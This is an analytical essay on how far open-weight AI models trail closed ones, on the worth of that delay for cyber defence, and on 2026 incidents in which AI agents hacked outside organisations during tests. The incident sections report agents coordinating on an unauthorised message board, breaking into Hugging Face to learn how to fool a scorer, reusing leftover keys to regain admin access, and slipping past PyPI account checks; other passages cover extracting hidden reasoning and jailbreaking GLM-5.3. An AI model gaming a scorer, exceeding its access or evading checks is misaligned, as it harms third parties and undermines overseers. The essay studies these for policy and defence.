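Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated that open models had trailed closed ones on this index by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, whereas Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model when it came out.

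Epoch AI estimated the lag again in May 2026 with a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Because index scores are uncertain, the researchers resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. If they had required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average gap would have been six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6, below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had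 scored the previous November. By the stricter rule, K2.6 was at least five months behind on the day it came out, and more than six by the end of May.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of tasks instead of an index. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and got a lag of about 4.4 months. It also estimated that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, which makes it possible to convert the lag into a difference in ability:

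ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Mozilla's fit to someone else's data implies that when the best closed model can do 12-hour tasks, the best open one can do tasks of about seven hours. The fit is simplified, and Mozilla campaigns for open AI, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

A fourth method keeps the benchmarks separate. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a threshold on a benchmark, such as 40% or 45%, and an open model passing the same threshold. Across 17 benchmarks and about 110 of these crossings, the lag in 2026 was roughly 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones.

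### Estimates of hacking ability

Several groups have measured the gap in hacking ability separately. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the most detailed comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It used two kinds of test.

In the first test, models attempted 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five tries at each. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. In the second test, models attacked simulated computer networks from start to finish. One network requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly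 seven months before it.

AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) came to a similar view of GLM-5.2, judging that it was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

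Two other estimates fall within or near AISI's range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study that used 291 hacking tasks and found that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the leading open model on a hacking version of Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier.

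| What the lag refers to | Date of estimate | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General index, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3.5 |
| General index, average for January to May (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| Length of task (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 2 at release, 3 a month later |
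| Narrow hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 |
| Attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | July 2026 | almost 7 |
| Hacking index, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

### Why the figures differ

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they define catching up differently. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, 130 days after the first closed model that Raschka considers its equal. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found that R1 was 12 points short on their selection of reasoning tests. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025, so they put the catch-up time at 8.5 months, twice Raschka's figure.

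The difference between public and private tests is probably more important. Test questions on the internet can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then answer them correctly without being able to solve similar problems. A developer can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble the test. All developers have some incentive to do this. Epoch AI thinks makers of open models do it more aggressively, and warns that its figures may therefore understate the lag.

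The private figures may be wrong too, by overstating the lag. Testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. A few closed developers have also had some access to nominally private tests. The true lag on unfamiliar problems could be less than 8 to 10 months, but it is unlikely to be as short as the lag measured on public tests.

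The size of the gap depends on the index too. On Artificial Analysis' other general score, the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro initially scored 55 points, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 with 58. An index that gives more weight to coding will favour open models more than one that emphasises office work.

Epoch AI also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This figure is easy to confuse with the open-weight lag, but it includes closed Chinese models and leaves out open American ones such as Llama, which led the open models for part of the period.

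### Abilities an agent needs when it works alone

An unsupervised agent has to stay on course through a long task and notice its own mistakes. Small differences in reliability matter much more for this than for answering single questions. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, and neither can recover from an error. The first would finish a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99^100) and the second 13% (0.98^100). Real agents do recover from some errors, but the way errors compound may partly explain why GLM-5.2 looked worse on whole networks than on narrow tasks.

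Mozilla's comparisons show a similar pattern. Kimi K3 was within a point of the best closed models on command-line tasks and slightly ahead at building websites. It did worse at professional knowledge work, where Claude Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. When models had to find several facts scattered through a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%, a serious weakness for an agent on a long job. The developers themselves reported many of these scores.

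Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for their own daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around Fable 5, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

An operator can make up some of the difference by spending more. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks 3.1 hours long with two million tokens and 10.5 hours long with ten million. Open models are cheaper to run, so the same budget buys more attempts. AISI estimated that a full-length attack on one of its networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But extra spending doesn't always help, since GLM-5.2 stalled despite an allowance of 100 million tokens.

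For an agent acting alone, six or seven months is therefore a better working estimate of the lag than three or four. That estimate is for people who can run the largest open models, and anyone limited to a gaming graphics card is further behind.

### Closed models that the public can't use

All these estimates compare open models with closed models that people outside the laboratories can use, but the laboratories also have better ones. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones. Her sources are anonymous, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models carried out the Hugging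 Face break-in.

Part of the difference is the ordinary delay between training and release. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public 218 days after it finished training the model. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable 5. If the delay for Fable 5.1 had also been 114 days, K3.1 Pro would have been 207 days behind on 3 December instead of 93. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic hasn't said when it finished training Fable 5.1.

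Developers do not release every model they build. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's staff were making heavy use of a model the company did not plan to release. The model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Developers can also withhold some of a model's abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to initially limit access to Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

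Whether to compare open models with the closed models available to the public or with those laboratories keep internal depends on the question. A fraudster deciding whether to download a model will compare it with the closed models he could rent instead, so the lag behind public models is the relevant one. Internal models matter more for judging how dangerous the agents that laboratories run themselves could be, and no open model yet matches those internal models.

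### How much copying from closed models helps

Open models may be this close partly because their developers train them to imitate the outputs of closed ones, a technique called distillation. The most valuable outputs are the reasoning steps a model writes down while working through a problem, which closed developers usually hide. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) describes an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security work in which models trained on the exact reasoning did better than models trained on summaries of it.

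OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes an operation that began by early July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models until the models repeated their hidden reasoning, without breaking into OpenAI's systems. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI blamed Moonshot. The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* reported in October that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied on GPT-6 Astra.

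Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to its own changes to the model's design. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) sides with Moonshot in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. After American companies strengthened their defences, Chinese developers released no flagship model for about two months, and some people concluded that they depended on distillation. 佘 replies that K3.1 Pro then appeared despite those defences.

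Neither the pause nor its end is strong evidence. Moonshot released K2.5 in January, K2.6 in April, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October, so a gap of about three months is normal for it. The defences were also still weak when K3.1 Pro came out. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. If distillation matters a lot, the next generation of Chinese models should fall further behind, unless their developers find another way to extract the reasoning.

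Nobody has published a credible estimate of how many months distillation saves. Distillation can't eliminate the lag, because a developer has to wait for a closed model to become available, collect its outputs and then train on them, but this can be quick. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September and K3.1 Pro was in service by 23 October, so if Moonshot used Astra's outputs in K3.1 Pro, the process took about seven weeks.

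### Whether the lag is growing or shrinking

AISI estimates that open models trailed closed ones at hacking by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, and by 4 to 7 months in July 2026. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and find that the time open models need to match the first closed model of an era has halved each time. It was 8.5 months in the reasoning era and is between 4.8 and 6 months in the current era of agents. Three eras is a small sample, and closed developers have usually released better models by the time an open model matches the first closed model of an era.

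Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, which also suggests convergence. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This forecast depends heavily on a few recent models, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

In the 17-benchmark comparison, however, the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared, and has grown since. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from about three months to four, but Epoch changed its method between the two estimates, and four months is within the earlier estimate's margin of error. Raschka's figures for individual releases show no clear trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

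Much of the change in the gap between open and closed models is cyclical, as the gap narrows after an open release and widens after a closed one. Artificial Analysis expected the release of K3.1 Pro's weights to cut the gap on its Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. By 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. A measurement taken just after either kind of release can therefore mislead people about whether open models are catching up.

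The public lag between open and closed models seems to have stayed at several months since 2024, with no reliable trend. It could lengthen quickly if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice the lag of K3.1 Pro.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same, if closed models improve faster than they used to. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic now release a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the first era. A four-month lag used to be about half the time between releases and is now more than twice that time, although each release may be a smaller improvement.

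The lag between open models and publicly released closed ones may become a worse guide to the full gap as laboratories grow more cautious. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the laboratories did this, open models would catch up with the best public closed models, and the measured lag would fall to zero while the laboratories' internal models continued to improve.

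## What a delay of several months is worth

As long as open models trail closed ones by several months, anyone who wants an untethered agent has to wait that long for each new ability. Supporters of tethering can therefore reply that tethering closed models is worthwhile even if nobody can tether open ones. The strength of this reply depends mostly on what people do during the wait.

### How much tethers postpone

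Let C(t) be the capability of the best closed model that the public can use at time t (here C stands for capability, not cost), and let L be the lag. Untethered agents have to run on open models, so the best of them have capability

C(t − L)

If closed developers published their weights on the day they released a model, untethered agents could have C(t) instead. As it is, untethered agents reach each capability level L later than closed models do. Tethers therefore delay untethered agents by at most L at each level, and they don't keep them from reaching any level as long as somebody keeps publishing better open models.

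The delay is shorter than L if the tethers are weak, because a criminal who can get a closed model to do the work under a false name doesn't need to wait for an open one. The delay is longer than L for people who can only run small models at home.

Suppose the lag is four months for general ability, the average Epoch AI measured, and six months for hacking, which is near the middle of recent estimates. Suppose also that a developer finishes a model on 1 January and uses it only internally for three months.

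| | General ability | Hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has it | 1 January | 1 January |
| Customers can use it | 1 April | 1 April |
| An open model matches it | 1 August | 1 October |
| Delay since release | 4 months | 6 months |
| Delay since the developer had it | 7 months | 9 months |

The three internal months lengthen the total delay only if open developers need to learn from the released model. If they would have reached the same level by themselves, keeping the closed model internal doesn't slow them down. They would still catch up on 1 May and 1 July, and the delay after release would shrink to one month and three months. Distillation probably accounts for some of their progress, but nobody knows how much. The internal months also do little for outside defenders unless the developer gives them access or tells them what is coming.

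To see what the delay is worth, suppose that defenders need D months to prepare for a new ability, and start as soon as a closed model has it. The time during which untethered agents have the ability and defenders aren't ready is

unprotected months = max(0, D − L)

With D = 10 and L = 6, the result is four months instead of ten, or seven if defenders start three months late. This calculation leaves out a lot, including that defences are never complete, but it separates the delay itself from how people use it.

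### The case for adapting

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare.

According to Toner, the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level falls quickly once somebody has reached it. To permanently stop a fixed ability from spreading, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, a government must therefore watch more and more people with smaller and smaller machines. She compares this to nuclear bombs needing less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*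 adds that controlling real nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although they depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay open releases a little, and she values the existing lag for this reason. The other is to forecast dangerous abilities before any model has them. If defenders get F months' warning from forecasts and act on it, the unprotected time falls to max(0, D − L − F). She thought the warning about AI helping novices create known pathogens had already come.

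Bernardi and colleagues argue more broadly in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that society should reduce the harm an AI ability does once it has spread, as a complement to controlling the ability itself. They distinguish measures that avoid harmful use, defend against it, and remedy the damage. For hacking, these might be arresting criminals, patching software and keeping backups. Backups help against any attacker, so an organisation can start keeping them without knowing which AI ability will arrive next.

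The most obvious use of the time is to patch software, but developers can also use it to study an ability while it exists only in models they can still change or withdraw. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. The developer of a closed model with this problem could retrain it for every customer at once, but users of GLM-5.3 can keep running it even if Z.ai publishes a better version.

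Studying a closed model may also help with what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be vulnerable in the meantime. The dilemma is less severe if the evidence comes from a model that somebody can still switch off.

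Defenders can also use the time to learn to detect attacks. A company can have a frontier agent attack the company's own network and study the traces it leaves, before criminals have an agent as capable. This kind of evidence is scarce. AISI tests models on simulated networks that have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the tests don't measure whether the agents would get caught.

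The replies to Toner mostly question whether adaptation can keep up. One reader asked why society should adapt faster and faster when it could slow down the technology. Slowing the frontier would postpone dangerous abilities for everyone, but competing laboratories and probably governments would have to coordinate, whereas a closed developer can keep its weights private on its own. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) instead proposes making open release depend on evidence that a model is safe, while also preparing society. L would then depend on the danger, but only for developers who accept the condition.

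Toner expects adaptation to fail if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also limits her argument to misuse and is less hopeful that people can adapt to AI systems that escape control.

### Hacking as a test case

Hacking in 2026 is the best available test of what a delay is worth, because a developer deliberately created one and an open model has since come close to ending it.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to break in. Anthropic expected other models to gain this ability, so it initially gave access only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak.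 AISI reports that in April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed.

Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Developers then have to fix each flaw, and users have to install the fix. The most detailed figures on fixes come from the Firefox browser. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, although many of these bugs may have been of little use to an attacker.

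Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change partly to better models and partly to better techniques for directing them and filtering their output. The better techniques are encouraging because defenders can keep using them when the next model arrives. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

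Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. This created a small adaptation buffer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's approach with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. The weights came out about 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, the weights followed just over six months later, but outside defenders had Mythos for less than five of those months.

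GLM-5.3 seems to have nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at writing exploits but to be further behind at carrying out whole attacks. Fasano and colleagues think that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived", and found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for caution about open weights, so it has some incentive to emphasise the danger. Epoch AI's hacking index suggests a larger gap. It put GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier, which, counting back from August, means models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result for an open model but behind the leaders.

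In June 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, put the delay at 4 to 8 months. Counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, that gives a window from early August to early December. GLM-5.3's weights came out near the start of the window. Raschka dates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to 4 November, almost seven months after the announcement, and early benchmark results suggested that this model might be better at this kind of work. Mollick's range therefore looks about right. Counted from June, however, the window would have started in October, at least a month too late for exploit writing.

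### What the defenders' head start achieved

The best evidence on whether defenders had done enough comes from an experiment on Firefox. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), Ament, Edelman and Barry of Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the "patch gap", the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Firefox's code is public, so an attacker can read a new fix, work out what was wrong and attack people who don't have it yet.

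GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. It built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Setting up the experiment cost much more, and total spending on Firefox exceeded $100,000. The team also spent about $100,000 attacking Chrome and failed, though a more capable model or better prompts might have worked.

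This result is disappointing for the optimistic view, because few programs had received as much attention from Mythos as Firefox. Fixing hundreds of flaws wasn't enough, since every later fix gave attackers a hint. The attacks on the newest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

Anthropic had already shown that the patch gap was dangerous. Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working exploits. It also built 8 full attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. Defenders therefore had reason to release updates faster before an open model could build such attacks. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but an attacker who needs only 12 hours can still strike before the next update. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready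 to ship, which takes few resources but requires open-source projects to change how they work.

In October, many serious vulnerabilities became public within days of each other, and some people called the month "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight problems, including flaws in the code-hosting service GitLab and some Linux vulnerabilities that somebody posted in the wrong group chat. The most prominent, PHP2Shell, led to attacks. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who took full control of 25 servers with AI assistance, but this doesn't establish that the attacker used an open model.

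In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, revisits his claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become an open model in April. He had made that claim because little had visibly changed in the month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. He largely stands by it but admits to being nervous, and he now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive period of repairs. He also points out that finding an exploit is one stage of an attack, and that somebody using the Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit the page.

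The delay achieved little if Lambert is right about April, but his evidence comes from September, after defenders had spent five months finding and fixing flaws. A release in April would have given attackers the same tool while those flaws were still open. The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is therefore at least as consistent with a useful delay as with an unnecessary one. A month is also a short time for attackers to plan and carry out attacks and for others to notice them.

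The delay put defenders who weren't in the programmes at a disadvantage. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents with the open model GLM-5.2, because guardrails stopped American frontier models from helping. In *a year to fix security*, a programmer who writes as jyn says Glasswing and Daybreak did a lot of good, but thinks almost anyone with some savings can now run attacks continuously with the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. The security of a small company that had no access to Mythos and depends on its suppliers for updates may not have changed during much of the head start.

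### Harms with no quick defence

Software is a favourable case because a company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of people. Other defences take much longer. Toner's examples for biology include stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and developing a universal flu vaccine. A government could make progress on the first two in several months, but a vaccine could take many years. If D is 60 months, a six-month lag cuts the unprotected time to 54 months.

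Even against hacking, some defences take a long time to put in place. Toner worries that it may be extremely difficult to overhaul security at the companies that run critical infrastructure. A power company may have equipment that it can't easily update or take out of service. Software patches also can't stop people from believing a convincing scam.

A delay is still useful where defence is slow. If untethered agents at a given level of ability would cause a certain amount of harm each month, postponing that level by six months avoids six months of that harm. This matters more for frequent crimes such as fraud than for a single catastrophe, which an attacker might carry out later. For a catastrophe, the delay helps mainly if defenders or the police can use the time to make the attack less likely to succeed.

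Toner anticipates another way the C(t − L) model can fail. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes existing open models much better at hacking. People who have already downloaded the weights could use it at once, so defenders might have almost no warning. Better agent software or a larger computing budget can have a similar but smaller effect. A test of an open model on its release date is therefore a lower bound on what people will eventually do with it.

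### When progress speeds up

A six-month lag covers more progress when models improve faster. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. The study's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones was also 5.7 months. With that lag, closed models would be able to complete tasks about 1.5 times as long as open ones at the older rate (2^(5.7 ÷ 9.8)) and twice as long at the newer rate.

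This makes tethers more valuable and the defenders' job harder at the same time. Let d be the number of months in which ability doubles. Closed models have ability C(t), untethered agents have C(t − L), and defenders are ready for C(t − D). Measured in doublings, the distances between them are

ability that tethers withhold = L ÷ d

ability that defenders aren't ready for = (D − L) ÷ d

With D = 10, L = 6 and d = 6, tethers keep untethered agents one doubling behind the closed frontier, but those agents are still two thirds of a doubling ahead of the defences. If progress speeds up so that d = 3, tethers keep them two doublings behind the frontier, but they are then one and a third doublings ahead of the defences, compared with three and a third without tethers. Someone who expects rapid progress therefore has more reason to keep tethers, though less reason to rely on them.

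The calculation assumes that D stays the same. D could rise, because a larger jump in ability may require more preparation, and security teams may still be dealing with the last one. It could also fall if defenders use the best closed models to work faster, as Mozilla did in April. AI can speed up finding and fixing flaws much more easily than replacing a power company's old equipment, so D will probably fall most where it was already short.

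## What still holds a misaligned agent from a closed lab

The lag holds back people who want an untethered agent. Misaligned agents inside law-abiding companies are a different problem, which the objection's fourth premise leaves out. The developer keeps these agents' weights and should be able to switch the agents off no matter what models other people download.

Recent incidents provide some evidence on whether tethering works. Between July and September 2026, four American developers disclosed or confirmed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic published enough detail to show which tethers worked and how long it took anyone to use them.

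### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could really do. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI never intended to release.

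The best outside account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents wanted to pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the exercises had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the exercises that came up on the message board. The agents concluded that they would have to fool the automated scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

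Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that they didn't look for replacement computing power either, so he calls them rogue but not self-sovereign.

The custody tether held, but OpenAI was slow to use it. OpenAI's technical report says that one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI began halting the tests on 19 July, after another alert, and connected the intrusion with its own agents only the next day. By 23 July it had shut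 down everything that used the internal model's family and locked away the weights. Six days later it found one more version still running and shut that down too.

The shutdown began eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and six days after the break-in ended. Wijk and colleagues attribute the drop in activity on 12 July partly to the agents finding little of use and partly to many of them, including all the main coordinators, reaching the end of their runs. The custody tether helped Hugging Face only by limiting how long each agent ran.

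It may have prevented something worse. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. This shows a weakness in the tether, because a company can switch off an agent only while it controls the machines the agent runs on. Shutting down a model also doesn't remove what it has already left on other machines. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to another system.

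OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved the monitors with hindsight. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

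Custody also helped identify whose agents they were. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face had found an OpenAI address in its records. If the agents had been running on a private machine, Hugging Face would have had no company to compare evidence with, and perhaps no address it could trace.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic reviewed its own tests because of OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. A fourth came to light in August while staff were collecting records for METR. All four happened in exercises built by the security firm Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake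 had left the connection open, so Claude could get online without breaking out of anything.

| Model | What it crossed | Who found out, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Third parties' systems, in January | Anthropic in August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company with the same name as the fictional target | Anthropic on 24 July |
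| Claude Mythos 5 | The software registry PyPI, 15 systems that ran its package, and a security company's database | PyPI's security systems after about an hour, Anthropic on 24 July |
| Anthropic's internal research model | One company's web application | Anthropic on 24 July |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | An unnamed company's internal systems | Public from 6 August |

As far as Anthropic's accounts show, nobody used the custody tether during any of its four incidents. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic wrote to the victims of the first three incidents and reached two companies, neither of which had noticed anything. Anthropic discovered the January incident about seven months after it happened.

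Custody did give Anthropic records to search. It eventually widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Someone who runs a downloaded model can delete the records or never keep any, and has little reason to search them for victims.

The Mythos 5 incident also tested the service tether. To publish a malicious package, the agent needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number, including looking for cryptocurrency, but all failed. Then it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. The checks slowed the agent down, but it needed only one lax provider to get past them. PyPI's automatic systems later removed the package, which limited the damage even though no one at Anthropic knew about it.

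How misaligned these agents were is debatable. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, since the agents had believed everything they could reach was part of the exercise. But when researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped by itself once it realised its target was real, but in most reruns it continued the attack. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

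The incident at Meta had the same cause as those at Anthropic. Mann made it public in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reporting that Muse Spark 1.1 had changed the other company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Irregular calling it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" Anthropic had disclosed. Google also confirmed that one of its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a different kind of case, in which the British AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took unauthorised actions online.

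These incidents show that the fourth premise is too strong. Identifiable companies ran all of these agents, and several of the agents did real damage. The incidents don't show what share of the danger comes from such companies, because developers that search their records and publish what they find will seem to have more incidents than private operators who do neither.

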